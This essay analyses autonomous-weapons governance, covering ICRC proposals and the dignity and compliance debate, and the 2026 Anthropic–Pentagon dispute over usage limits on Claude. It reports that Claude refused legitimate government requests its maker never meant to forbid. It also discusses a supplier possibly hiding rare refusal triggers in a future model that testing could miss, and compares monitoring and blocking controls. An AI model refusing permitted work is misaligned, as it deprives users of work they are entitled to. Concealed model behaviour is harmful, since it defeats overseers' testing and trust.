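The ICRC wants to prohibit only two kinds of autonomous weapons, unpredictable ones and ones that target people, according to Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026). In the article's AFP interview, Laurent Gisel, who heads the organisation's arms unit, says that the risk to civilians is limited when a warship's guns fire automatically at incoming missiles on the high seas.

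The ICRC holds that commanders must be satisfied before launch that every possible strike would be lawful, and the argument against unpredictable weapons rests on this view. Commanders can't be satisfied of this if a weapon's learned behaviour might produce a strike that nobody had considered. Spoljaric (2024), in *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric*, objects in particular to letting opaque machine learning control the use of force. A weapon can also repeat the same error across many strikes. Maurer, in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, imagines one that mistakes civilian buses for troop transports and attacks every bus over a wide area before anyone can switch it off. A soldier who made the same mistake would probably be stopped after attacking the first bus.

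For weapons that target people, the main legal difficulty is that a person's status can change in a moment. A soldier may surrender or be wounded after the weapon is activated, whereas a tank's status does not change in this way. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC says it is hard to envisage a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. It adds that criminals and armed groups might acquire such weapons, and that police forces might adopt them even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

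The ICRC's proposed wording would ban any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. It would limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and radars. An earlier draft included that limit, but the July 2026 draft did not.

These rules would be fairly easy to check, which is a large part of their appeal. For example, a reviewer can read a weapon's target profile and see whether it includes people. But it is much harder to decide whether a weapon is predictable enough, and countries would need to agree on a test to apply a ban on unpredictable weapons consistently. The ban on targeting people would also still allow attacks that kill them, because a drone that attacks only trucks will still kill their drivers.

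### The case that existing law is enough

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepted that people must keep control but wanted each state to decide how. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war causes.

In 2025 the United States objected that "human control" was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It argued that states interpret such phrases differently, so if they adopted one as a standard, they would appear to agree but act differently in practice. It wanted the experts to spell out what the existing rules require and which measures help armies follow them.

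Much of this is right. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks and burning a petrol station without a military reason, so neither prohibition requires a new treaty. "Human control" is vague, because Britain can satisfy its own version by having someone set a weapon's parameters. A clear account of how the proportionality rule applies to a two-hour search might protect more people than a general phrase about control.

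But rules that are good enough on paper may still not give anyone else grounds for trust. Existing law mostly leaves each state to judge its own weapons in private. It is also unclear about when a retrained recogniser needs a new review, as the American delegation acknowledged. The United States wants more practical detail, yet it helped remove predictability and reliability from a text meant to list practical measures. The claim that autonomy will reduce harm is a prediction about how well machines will perform. Published tests could support it, but Russia has offered only a general assurance.

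### Complying badly, and choosing at all

The ICRC and many campaigners object to machines that target people for two reasons, which are easy to confuse because the same people hold both. They believe that machines will comply badly with the law, and that a machine shouldn't choose which people to kill, however well it complies. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021) treats the first as a legal concern and the second, separately, as an ethical one.

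A hypothetical case shows how the objection about compliance differs from the ethical one. Suppose that soldiers mistakenly shoot 4 out of every 100 enemies who try to surrender, and that a new machine shoots only 1. If those rates held up in battle, compliance would become a reason to use the machine, but the ethical objection would be unchanged.

That objection is usually put in terms of human dignity. Gisel says that these weapons reduce human beings to data, and that a machine process ends up deciding who lives and who dies. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

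1. Killing a person, even lawfully, is grave enough that someone should make a judgement about that person and answer for it.
2. A weapon that fires when sensor readings match a profile makes no such judgement, and its user didn't know whom it would find.
3. So nobody has made the judgement, and this wrongs the person killed even if that person was a lawful target.

Critics of the objection reply that much of the killing in war involves no judgement about individuals. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the people in it. Defenders of the objection can answer that the gunner has at least judged that it is permissible to attack that trench at that moment. That answer is fair, but a commander who sends a drone against a trench known to hold only enemy soldiers has made the same judgement. If this judgement is what matters, the objection is strong against a weapon that searches a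 district for people for hours and rather weak against one confined to a single position for a minute.

A firmer version of the argument holds that killing a person because they match a profile is degrading in itself, whatever the area or time. It also values a kind of restraint that the law doesn't require, which is sparing an enemy out of recognition that he is a fellow human being. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) collects accounts of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights, saw him bathing or lighting a cigarette, and didn't fire. Engineers could program a machine not to fire at bathers, but it would spare them without recognising them as fellow human beings.

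The difficulty with the dignity objection is that people would die whom a better machine would have saved. They have dignity too, and some of them would presumably choose to be judged by whichever system was less likely to shoot them. People who accept the objection have to say how many extra deaths they would tolerate to uphold it. Anyone who rejects it but would feel uneasy about a perfectly accurate machine executing condemned prisoners has to explain that unease.

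Better tests, narrower missions and stricter reviews could, at least in principle, resolve the worry about compliance, but no test result could answer the objection based on dignity. People who hold that objection would be satisfied only by a limit on what the weapon may target, and they would hardly accept one that a ministry can waive in an emergency.

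## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two limits on how the Pentagon could use its Claude AI models. It refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Unlike directives and treaties, which governments set for themselves, these limits came from a supplier. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic wouldn't agree, the Pentagon barred the company from its supply chain.

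Claude is a large language model, software that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to generate answers. It is not an autonomous weapon. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses, most of which are decision support.

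### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months, gave it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

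In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, pointing out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

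On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei and written the Pentagon's risk assessment, emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

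### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March. In the California case, Judge Lin blocked the measures that month and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" that may sabotage a system. Lin found no reason to think Anthropic would do so, and found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it. The government conceded that no statute allowed it to forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic.

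The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three judges upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. The law covers "any person" who might manipulate a technology to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas considered manipulation a "certainty" because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but thought its motives irrelevant under the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain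 risk*.

The rulings are compatible on what the two laws mean, but they conflict on why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that the appeals court held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing contract terms, not for its speech.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s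 Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Other federal agencies may still use Claude (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

### Not reliable enough, or wrong even if lawful

Anthropic gives mainly different arguments for its two limits. On weapons, Amodei argues that today's most advanced models "are simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets without a person involved. This argument concerns trust in both the models' technical performance and their choice of targets. Amodei accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence, and says the Pentagon did not accept Anthropic's offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

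Tests could therefore settle this argument, at least in principle. Each new model would need its own tests, since a claim about the models of February 2026 may not be true of later ones. The results would also depend on the setting. A model that can't be trusted to tell soldiers from farmers might still be good enough to direct a ship's guns at incoming missiles, so the reliability argument doesn't support a ban on every autonomous weapon. A blanket ban does have the advantage of simplicity. A company that can't see how the military uses its model couldn't enforce a rule such as "only on the high seas".

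The Pentagon could fairly reply that it doesn't want unreliable weapons either. It tests each new Claude model before using it, and its directive on autonomous weapons already requires realistic trials and senior approval. On that view, the two sides disagree about who should judge whether a model is ready. Anthropic knows more about how its models fail, while the Pentagon knows more about the missions. Lin's order gives no error rates that would show which of them was right about Claude.

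The argument about surveillance is different, because a more accurate model would make the problem worse. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei says AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on a scale the law wasn't written for. His argument concerns legal-ethical trust, since he holds that complying with the law isn't enough.

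The two arguments overlap a little. Anthropic also warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a problem of reliability. Amodei objects to autonomous weapons partly because they lack proper oversight, which better target recognition wouldn't provide.

### The Pentagon's case

The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters choose the president and Congress, Congress makes the law, and courts can enforce it, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. On this view, if a lawful use of AI is wrong, the remedy is to change the law. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

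The military argues that it needs dependable tools, because forces can't plan operations well around one that might refuse a task. Anthropic's limits are also unclear in places. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether "lethal autonomous warfare" includes a drone that chooses among vehicles in an area an officer has approved. According to a court declaration by Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a unit under attack can't wait for a company's approval.

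The problem grows with the number of suppliers. If an operation depends on 20 suppliers, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to it, the chance that at least one objects is 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰). These figures are invented, but they show why an army might resist even one narrow and well-meant veto.

The Pentagon also had some evidence for its position. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had refused government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the refusals came from the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. None of these refusals involved weapons, which arguably helps the Pentagon's case, because they show that training can make a model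 refuse legitimate work that its maker never meant to forbid.

Accounts of another incident conflict. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied on evidence that Anthropic had called a potential operation a breach of its terms. Lin describes only an unnamed executive who "questioned" Claude's use in an operation, and notes that Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection. According to press reports that Anthropic filed in court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Even Lin's milder account could worry a commander planning another operation.

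All this gives the Pentagon a strong reason to buy from someone else. Anthropic accepted that this was the Pentagon's choice and offered to help with the handover. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a defence of the Pentagon from a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. The case for the wider measures is much weaker, because a risk to military operations doesn't explain why a housing agency had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor couldn't use it for work unrelated to defence.

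### Anthropic's case

Amodei wrote to the Pentagon in January that Anthropic's limits on the use of its models came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and weren't meant to second-guess military operations. Suppliers often know things about their products that buyers don't. A company that knows its rope will snap under a climber's weight, for example, should refuse to sell it for climbing, even if the sale is legal and the climber insists.

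Limiting the Pentagon to "lawful" uses is also a weaker restriction than it sounds, because the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite Directive 3000.09. If they loosened it, a contract that allows all lawful uses would allow more. The Pentagon couldn't remove a contractual ban without Anthropic's consent, which is the main reason to want one for anyone who worries about what a future secretary might do.

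Finally, Anthropic announced its limits in advance, so a commander can plan to use something other than Claude for autonomous weapons. Katsas's "certainty" therefore counts partly in the company's favour, because a known restriction is much less dangerous in an operation than an unexpected failure. This doesn't excuse unplanned refusals like those at the disease-control agency, which weren't mentioned in any contract.

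Anthropic's case is weakest on its own authority to set limits. The public can't vote out its executives, who can also change those limits. They gave up most of the restrictions on military use during the negotiations, and later managers could drop the remaining two or add new ones for worse reasons. A company's limits are a useful additional safeguard, but they can't replace laws that bind every supplier.

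It is also unclear how much the two sides disagreed about actual uses. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was sincere, Anthropic's terms would have restricted little that the Pentagon wanted to do, and the dispute was over whether a supplier could restrict it at all. By June, however, the United States was reportedly pushing to deploy such weapons, so the Pentagon's intentions may have changed.

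### How the limits worked in practice

Anthropic could do very little to enforce its ban once the Pentagon had the model. The table compares the main ways to enforce limits on an AI model and describes how each worked on Claude Gov, the version for national-security users.

| Method | On Claude Gov | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Banned the two uses, but Anthropic couldn't detect or stop a breach | The wording, if someone publishes it |
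| Training | Influences which requests the model refuses | How the public version behaves, which may be different |
| Software that blocks requests | Anthropic's monitoring software could not intervene | Nothing in a classified system |
| Monitoring | Recorded a risk score for prompts, which Anthropic couldn't see | Nothing without access to the records |
| Testing before use | The Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new model | Only the results they release |

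The contract forbade using Claude to choose targets for an autonomous drone, but only the model's training could have made it refuse an officer's request to do so. The courts' descriptions of the restrictions appear contradictory, but both are accurate because they refer to these different methods. Lin stressed that the ban was purely contractual, while the appeals court stressed that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude".

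In a risk assessment, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later abandoned that claim. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't access it to alter it or shut it down. In the Washington case, the government said its "true concern" was that Anthropic might hide limits in a future model before delivering it, according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

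Ordinary testing might well miss such a limit. If it affected one request in 10,000, a thousand typical requests would have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Testers could improve their chances by testing the tasks Anthropic wanted to forbid, but they couldn't rule out a limit that depended on an unusual combination of details. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

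Every supplier of such models poses this risk, though, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. That left the government's argument that it couldn't trust Anthropic with the integrity of its models because the company had been hostile in the press. Public hostility is weak evidence of future sabotage, since a supplier that planned to tamper with its model secretly would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet. The Pentagon might still reasonably fear that people with strong convictions will act on them, but months of open argument suggest that Anthropic usually acted on its convictions by saying no.

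### What other companies accepted

Hegseth's January order made "any lawful use" the standard term for every company selling AI to the Pentagon. At the February meeting, he told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns and would never have a veto.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. The memo is poor evidence of what OpenAI agreed to, because Amodei was an angry competitor at the time, and Lin's order doesn't reproduce the contract.

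The value of a safety layer depends on how it works and who controls it. If it is software that blocks forbidden requests and OpenAI controls it, it could be a stronger limit than Anthropic's ban, because it wouldn't rely on users to comply. It would also give OpenAI more of a veto than Anthropic had. If the Pentagon can switch it off, it protects against accidental violations but not deliberate ones. Even under an "all lawful uses" clause, any company's model may refuse some lawful tasks because of how it was trained.

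Some employees of OpenAI and Google did not share their employers' position and filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

### What a soldier, an ally or a civilian can infer

A soldier who used Claude to plan operations learned almost nothing about how well it worked from the dispute. Hegseth had praised its abilities three days before banning it, and Anthropic says its government customers had given only good feedback on Claude's performance. The dispute showed the soldier that a tool can be withdrawn for reasons unrelated to its quality. Claude's replacement will make different mistakes, so the soldier's sense of when to doubt Claude's answers may no longer be much use.

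What counts as "lawful" depends on whose law applies. Additional Protocol I binds many American allies but not the United States, so if American forces may use software for any purpose that is lawful under American rules, an allied officer can't assume they will use it only in ways the officer's government accepts. Anthropic's ban would have been somewhat more informative, but the ally couldn't have checked whether American forces obeyed it. Allies would do better to agree on rules for the particular operation and ask who will enforce them.

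Anthropic's limits mattered less to civilians abroad than the publicity suggested. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, and the weapons limit still allowed people to use Claude to help choose targets. Claude's removal also doesn't show that autonomous attacks have become more or less likely. The Zaporizhzhia drone apparently didn't use a language model, so terms of use like Anthropic's wouldn't have stopped it.

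American civilians have more reason to care about the surveillance limit, but they can't verify that it is being followed either. Publishing the permitted uses in each contract would help, and would reveal much less than publishing a weapon's blind spots. Congress could also have an independent inspector with the right clearance review the risk scores and the prompts behind them, then report how often anyone had tried a forbidden use. This would not give the supplier any control over operations.
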